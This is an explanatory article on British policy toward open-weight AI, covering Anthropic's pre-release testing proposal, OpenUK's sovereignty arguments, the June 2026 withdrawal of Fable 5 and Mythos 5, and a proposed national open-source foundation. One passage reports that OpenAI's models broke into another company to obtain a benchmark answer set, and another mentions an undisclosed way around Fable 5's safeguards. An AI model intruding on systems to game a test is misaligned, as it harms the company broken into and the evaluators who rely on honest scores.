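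In a July 2026 statement of Anthropic's position, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed acting earlier, with mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Testers would look for cyber and biological dangers and for signs that a model might act against its developers' intentions. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and considered those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

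Amodei was responding to an open letter in support of open-weight models, which many technology companies signed but Anthropic did not, as Willison noted on his weblog. He agreed that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he rejected the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, attackers with a capable model might quickly create a dangerous virus, while a defence would take years to deploy. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

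An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI has published its own open-weight model.

Both companies would gain from rules that slowed their open rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among the critics who say greater scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. OpenUK had the same worry in 2023. Mishcon de Reya thinks Anthropic's exemption for less capable models is the right answer to that concern, but says AI companies should not set the threshold alone.

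Anthropic's proposal meets Brock's demand for equal treatment in one sense, because openness alone would not trigger a test. In practice the test would be harder for open models to pass, because of a real difference between the two kinds of release. If testers miss a danger in a closed model, the developer can later add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Testers of an open model have only one chance to find a danger, and they must assume that someone will remove the model's safeguards.

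### Opening the testing tools

Brock does not object to testing itself. In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, released its testing platform as open source. In Computing's *How the UK can stay one move ahead in AI policy chess*, she called this "a stroke of genius". Testers could use the platform for free and adapt it to their own systems. Others could build platforms on top of it, and if enough did, the British tool would become the default without any law requiring it. She contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, which she thought was so prescriptive that few companies could comply.

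Her argument is much stronger for testing platforms than for models. A testing platform is ordinary software, so outsiders can read the code, find mistakes in how it scores models and send in corrections, which users welcome because they want accurate results. The platform also gives attackers little help, since it only measures dangerous abilities.

The test questions and answers are riskier to publish than the platform. A developer could train a model on published answers and get a meaningless high score, and OpenAI's models even broke into another company to obtain a set. An institute can avoid this problem by publishing the platform and keeping some of the tests private.

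## The arguments from competition and British sovereignty

On competition, Brock argues that few companies can afford to train a leading model, and that if they all keep their weights private, everyone else has to build on their terms. A customer whose products depend on a closed model can't move that model to a cheaper supplier when the price goes up, and a start-up can't improve the model and sell a better version. OpenUK warned the Lords that a few companies could become the only holders of "critical technology that others must pay to use".

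Several companies can host the same open-weight model and compete on price. In its July 2026 report, OpenUK cites an estimate by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that open-weight models reach about 90% of the performance of comparable closed models at release, for about a fifth of the price. It also cites a finding by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that the cost of running models fell fiftyfold in three years. Openness doesn't explain the whole fall, because closed developers also compete with one another and chips have improved.

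Open weights remove only some kinds of lock-in. Tom Wilkinson, the Scottish government's chief data officer, told OpenUK that moving between two versions of one company's model is already difficult, because the same prompt can produce quite different answers. An open-weight model helps because a customer can keep the same version while changing hosts. But open weights make little difference to buyers who don't compare suppliers. Scotland's public bodies mainly use Microsoft Copilot, which they get through existing contracts, and Wilkinson doubted that anyone there was yet choosing between more and less open AI for finished systems.

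### The Llama leak and Google's memo

OpenUK's main historical evidence is how quickly outside developers began adapting the first Llama model after it leaked in March 2023. It told the Lords that this produced faster innovation than AI had seen before, and cited a leaked Google memo arguing that Google had "no moat", meaning no lasting advantage over free competitors.

The leak is good evidence that access to weights speeds up later work, because it spared developers the cost of a base model, which had been the obstacle. It doesn't show that closed models slow innovation overall. Outside developers could improve Llama only because Meta had paid to train it. Frontier labs pay for training partly by selling access to closed models, so a rule requiring them to publish their weights might speed up adaptation but leave less money for new models.

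The memo adds little to the argument. OpenUK acknowledged in its evidence that the memo was "simply the opinion of one employee", but its 2026 report omits that caution. The memo's commercial prediction also looks wrong so far. If free models had left closed developers with nothing to sell, investors would have abandoned them, yet Brock, in her introduction to the same report, calls the investment in American AI companies and their valuations unprecedented. The low-cost Chinese models released since 2025 are better evidence that outsiders can catch up.

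### The Lords committee's conclusions

In its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee shared OpenUK's concern about market power and recommended that the government make competition an explicit aim of AI policy. But the committee thought Britain would benefit from a mixture of open and closed models, and did not want the government to favour open ones. It also asked ministers to make sure that regulation did not stifle low-risk open models.

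The committee also called the risk of regulatory capture real and growing. Officials needed technical advice from industry, and the companies giving it could steer policy towards their own interests. The committee recommended better safeguards inside government, such as outside criticism of draft policies. This supports Brock's complaint about policy capture, though the same safeguards should apply to advice from OpenUK, which is also an industry body. Many organisations gave evidence on these points, so the committee's agreement with Brock does not show that OpenUK influenced it.

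### Three tiers of countries

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to use and control the AI it depends on without another state or company being able to cut it off. In her March 2026 paper for OpenUK, Brock divided countries into three tiers according to what they can afford:

- The United States and China can pay to develop frontier models.
- About ten "middle nations", including Britain, France, Germany, India, Canada and Singapore, can't afford frontier models but can invest in AI systems.
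- The remaining countries can only buy services from others.

Brock concludes that Britain should adapt existing open models and build the software around them, which developers call a harness. A harness connects a model to tools, stores its memory and limits what it may do. A small team can write one without a large data centre, and Brock expects more of the profit to come from harnesses as models become cheaper and more alike. She compared this to "selling picks and shovels" in a gold rush, in a statement quoted in OpenUK's press release, *AI Openness Report* (Lwin, 2026).

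Locai Labs, a British company founded in 2025, already works this way. It retrains open-weight models on British material and runs them on customers' own machines. When it trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on Welsh, the model's Welsh improved, but its results in mathematics, science and safety tests fell by around 50%. The company now mixes the new material with text the model itself generated, which preserves the older skills. Adapting a model is much cheaper than training one from scratch, but it still takes research.

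The three tiers leave out the option of training a smaller model from scratch. Brock lists India as a middle nation, and OpenUK reports that the Indian company Sarvam trained models for all 22 of the country's official languages on a budget of $50 million, using public computing power. Even Locai Labs is training its own models for national security customers, who need to know exactly what data went into the models. Brock's advice is sound for most commercial uses, but a government may need a home-grown model for its most sensitive work.

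### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Brock's best evidence that dependence is dangerous came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards that blocked its riskiest abilities, including some in cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

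The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, says Amazon had told White House officials about the problem that day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig recounts that Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. OpenUK's report says the government let selected American companies regain access on 24 June. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

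The withdrawal came from an export control directive, which the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic in a letter, as a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export controls of this kind. Brock wrongly writes that the United States imposed these controls "through Presidential Executive Orders", although a later section of OpenUK's report correctly describes a directive. Computer Weekly's *OpenUK calls for a UK version of the Linux Foundation* repeated her claim. President Trump did sign an executive order on AI on 2 June, but it set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release.

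The correction makes Brock's warning stronger. An executive order is public, so foreign governments can read it and plan around it. In this case, a department used its existing powers to write to one company, and customers around the world lost access the same day. It could do so again without a new law or executive order.

The withdrawal affected British researchers. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who maintains several widely used open-source projects, told OpenUK that without Fable he could no longer scan his own code for security flaws and had to wait for others to report them. His team turned to DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, which was expensive to run on the team's own machines. In *UK Sovereign AI*, written for Bristol's supercomputing centre, Hazell (2026) called the episode "a warning shot".

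Brock says American controls have driven users to Chinese open models. Madhavapeddy's case is consistent with this, and the Stimson Center expects other countries to react the same way. OpenUK also cites figures showing that Chinese open models handle about 45% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. But OpenUK gives no figures from before and after the withdrawal, and these models were also popular because they were cheap.

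### Foreign chips and Chinese models

Running open-weight models on their own machines would have protected British users in June, but would not have made them independent. OpenUK describes AI as a stack of five layers: energy and data centres at the bottom, then chips, data, models and applications. Open weights help with the model layer and make applications easier to build. OpenUK admits that openness does nothing to reduce dependence on the handful of companies that supply advanced chips. Locai Labs, for instance, runs its models on workstations built around chips from the American company Nvidia.

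The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China and could restrict sales to other countries too. A chip ban would act more slowly than the June directive, because machines Britain had already bought would keep working. Open weights and a stock of chips would therefore give Britain time to find another supplier. The government is trying to reduce Britain's dependence with a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, which includes a supercomputer due in 2030 (Stan, 2026, *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*).

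The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a British company that leaves an American supplier may come to depend on a Chinese one. Madhavapeddy conceded that his own switch "does trade one dependency for another". The new dependency is milder in one way, because a Chinese developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded under a permanent licence, but it can stop publishing new ones. By July 2026 Alibaba was offering its newest flagship, Qwen 3.7, only through its own cloud service, although versions 3.5 and 3.6 remained open. China's latest five-year plan also puts more emphasis on making money from AI, which gives other companies a reason to do the same.

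A user left with an old open model would fall further behind each month. Anastasia Stasenko, who runs the French-German AI company Pleias, argues in OpenUK's report that a community built on companies' open releases is "a tenancy", because it relies on their continued generosity. She wants publicly funded computing power and open training data, so that communities can produce their own models. Users could also turn to Western open-weight models, including those of France's Mistral and Nvidia's Nemotron family. But even Western models may be trained partly on data from Chinese ones. The American company Thinking Machines Lab used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the last stage of training its open model, Inkling.

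### Counting British projects

OpenUK counts AI repositories on GitHub to show that Britain is well placed to build the software around models. A repository holds a project's code and the history of its changes. In July 2026 it counted 1,131 in the United States, 685 in China and 161 in Britain, followed by 125 in Germany and 85 in France. The investment firm Runa Capital supplied the data, which cover only repositories with at least 1,000 stars. OpenUK assigned each repository to the country where its owner is located and left out those whose owners gave no location.

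A GitHub star is a bookmark that any user can add with a click, so stars measure attention, as OpenUK acknowledges, rather than use or quality. A project called Superpowers had 248,687 stars but only 36 contributors, while LangChain had 141,219 stars and 3,573 contributors. The star count is also a poor guide to who makes the best models, because developers mostly share models on Hugging Face, which doesn't record developers' countries. It probably understates China too, because developers there use GitHub less.

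OpenUK puts Britain's share at 7%, which is too high because it divides by 2,279, the sum of the figures for the seven countries it lists. The report counts 4,806 such repositories worldwide, which would make Britain's share between 3% and 4%, though some owners with no known location may be British. Another passage gives different national figures for June 2026 (1,288, 777 and 184) without explaining the difference, but Britain comes third in both sets.

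Britain's lead in Europe on this measure is recent. Between 2023 and 2026 its count rose from 83 to 184, while Germany's rose from 95 to 147. Germany was ahead in 2023, although Brock's March 2026 paper says Britain has "consistently" been first in Europe for AI openness. ITPro's *Markets do not stand still* covered an earlier OpenUK report which found that the growth of French AI projects had pushed Britain down the list.

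OpenUK counts 891 agentic projects, which help models carry out tasks on their own, but its press release sets the threshold at "100+ stars" and its report at 1,000 or more. The report's figure must be right, since it appears several times and matches Runa Capital's method, so the press release evidently dropped a zero. Of the 891 projects, 40% had no stars a year earlier, so the rankings could soon change again.

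Brock presents agents as a particular British strength. According to OpenUK, two of the best-known agent projects, AutoGPT and OpenClaw, began in Britain. But the total number of repositories doesn't support her claim. Britain has 27 agentic repositories and the United States has 265, a ratio of about one to ten, compared with one to seven for AI repositories in general.

Brock also says "the data tells us" that Britain should not put money into new large models. Star counts can't support that conclusion, because they don't measure what a British model would cost or earn. Her argument about Britain's limited budget is a better reason not to spend the money.

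### A national foundation

Open source creates a problem for any government that wants to profit from it, because foreign companies can use the code as freely as domestic ones can. Brock accepts this, writing that open-sourcing a country's innovation means "global enablement" and that a licence with geographical limits would amount to open washing. Yet in the same introduction she says Britain must stop giving its technologies to others "to hold, manage and monetise".

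Brock tries to reconcile the two with a national open-source foundation, a British institution that would look after code anyone could use. In the March paper, she proposed that the foundation hold code, standards and datasets that Britain had paid for, run the projects' governance, train developers, organise events and distribute British funding for open source. Government, companies and charities would fund it. Over time it would also help start-ups grow and would take a percentage of their revenue. Brock wants public funders to reserve 20% of their innovation spending for maintaining software and supporting the projects it relies on. The paper gives no budget for the foundation and leaves its detailed design to the next phase of work.

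Brock points to the Linux Foundation in the United States, which has a turnover of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and China's OpenAtom Foundation as models. Her main example of what Britain loses is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to other software. Making 10 AI applications work with 20 tools takes up to 200 separate connections without a standard, but only 30 with MCP, because each application and each tool needs just one. Two Anthropic engineers in London created MCP. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation announced that its new Agentic AI Foundation would hold MCP, along with technology from OpenAI and the payments company Block.

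The example shows that British-based engineers can produce important standards, but a British foundation might not have kept MCP. The engineers worked for an American company, and Britain had not paid for their work. David Soria Parra, one of the two, told OpenUK that Anthropic gave MCP away so that developers could trust it to remain neutral between companies. A foundation meant to advance British interests might find it harder to earn that trust, particularly from foreign competitors.

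Where a foundation is based still matters, because the foundation must obey local law and its leaders influence what a project does next. In October 2024 a group of Russian developers lost their positions as maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, although they could still contribute code. A British foundation would give Britain some protection against decisions like this. It could also bring jobs and expertise, but it couldn't reserve the profits for British companies. To earn those profits, Britain would need companies that sell services around the free code, so the start-up programme may matter more to Brock's economic case than where the code is held.

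The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, has instead proposed turning the government's in-house AI team, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, into an open-source lab that would adapt models for areas such as health and build tools for departments. Brock says her foundation would be "not a lab or a policy shop". The institute's plan could start sooner, since the team already exists, but it would do less for projects that begin outside government.

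### The government's response

The government expanded its support for open-source AI in June 2026. According to Saran's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wanted Britain to become the leading place for open-source AI developers. The UK government's *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026) announced computing time worth just over £500,000 for the best projects from a weekend competition, mentoring from the Incubator, and a board of ten developers under 30 to advise the minister. The computing time came to 160,000 hours on a single AI chip, or about 18 chips running for a year, which is enough to develop useful tools but far too little to train a leading model. An existing fellowship had already brought university experts into the Incubator to build open-source tools for public services.

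On 23 June, the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* announced a larger commitment of up to £60 million over six years for two university research labs. One of them, led by University College London, will develop open-source models that run on widely available hardware. The lab's head, David Barber, said this would reduce dependence on a few suppliers and boost British sovereignty. His argument is close to Brock's, and the funding weakens OpenUK's complaint a month later that open source was almost absent from British AI policy.

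Neither announcement mentions OpenUK. UKRI, which is funding the labs, had commissioned advice on open-source software from OpenUK, but neither announcement links that advice to the labs. OpenUK was dissatisfied with the board of young developers and hoped ministers would add more experienced people.

Government policy also departs from Brock's advice in another way. According to OpenUK, ministers have announced investment in a British frontier model, and a member of the founding team at Cosine, a company backing the project, has indicated that the model won't be open source. In July the new government closed the department that had led AI policy and gave the AI minister a seat in the Cabinet. Narayan still held the post on 2 December, when the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) named the first two winners of a scheme for British AI companies.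 Ministers are not known to have replied publicly to the foundation proposal, and Computer Weekly's July article about it included no government response.
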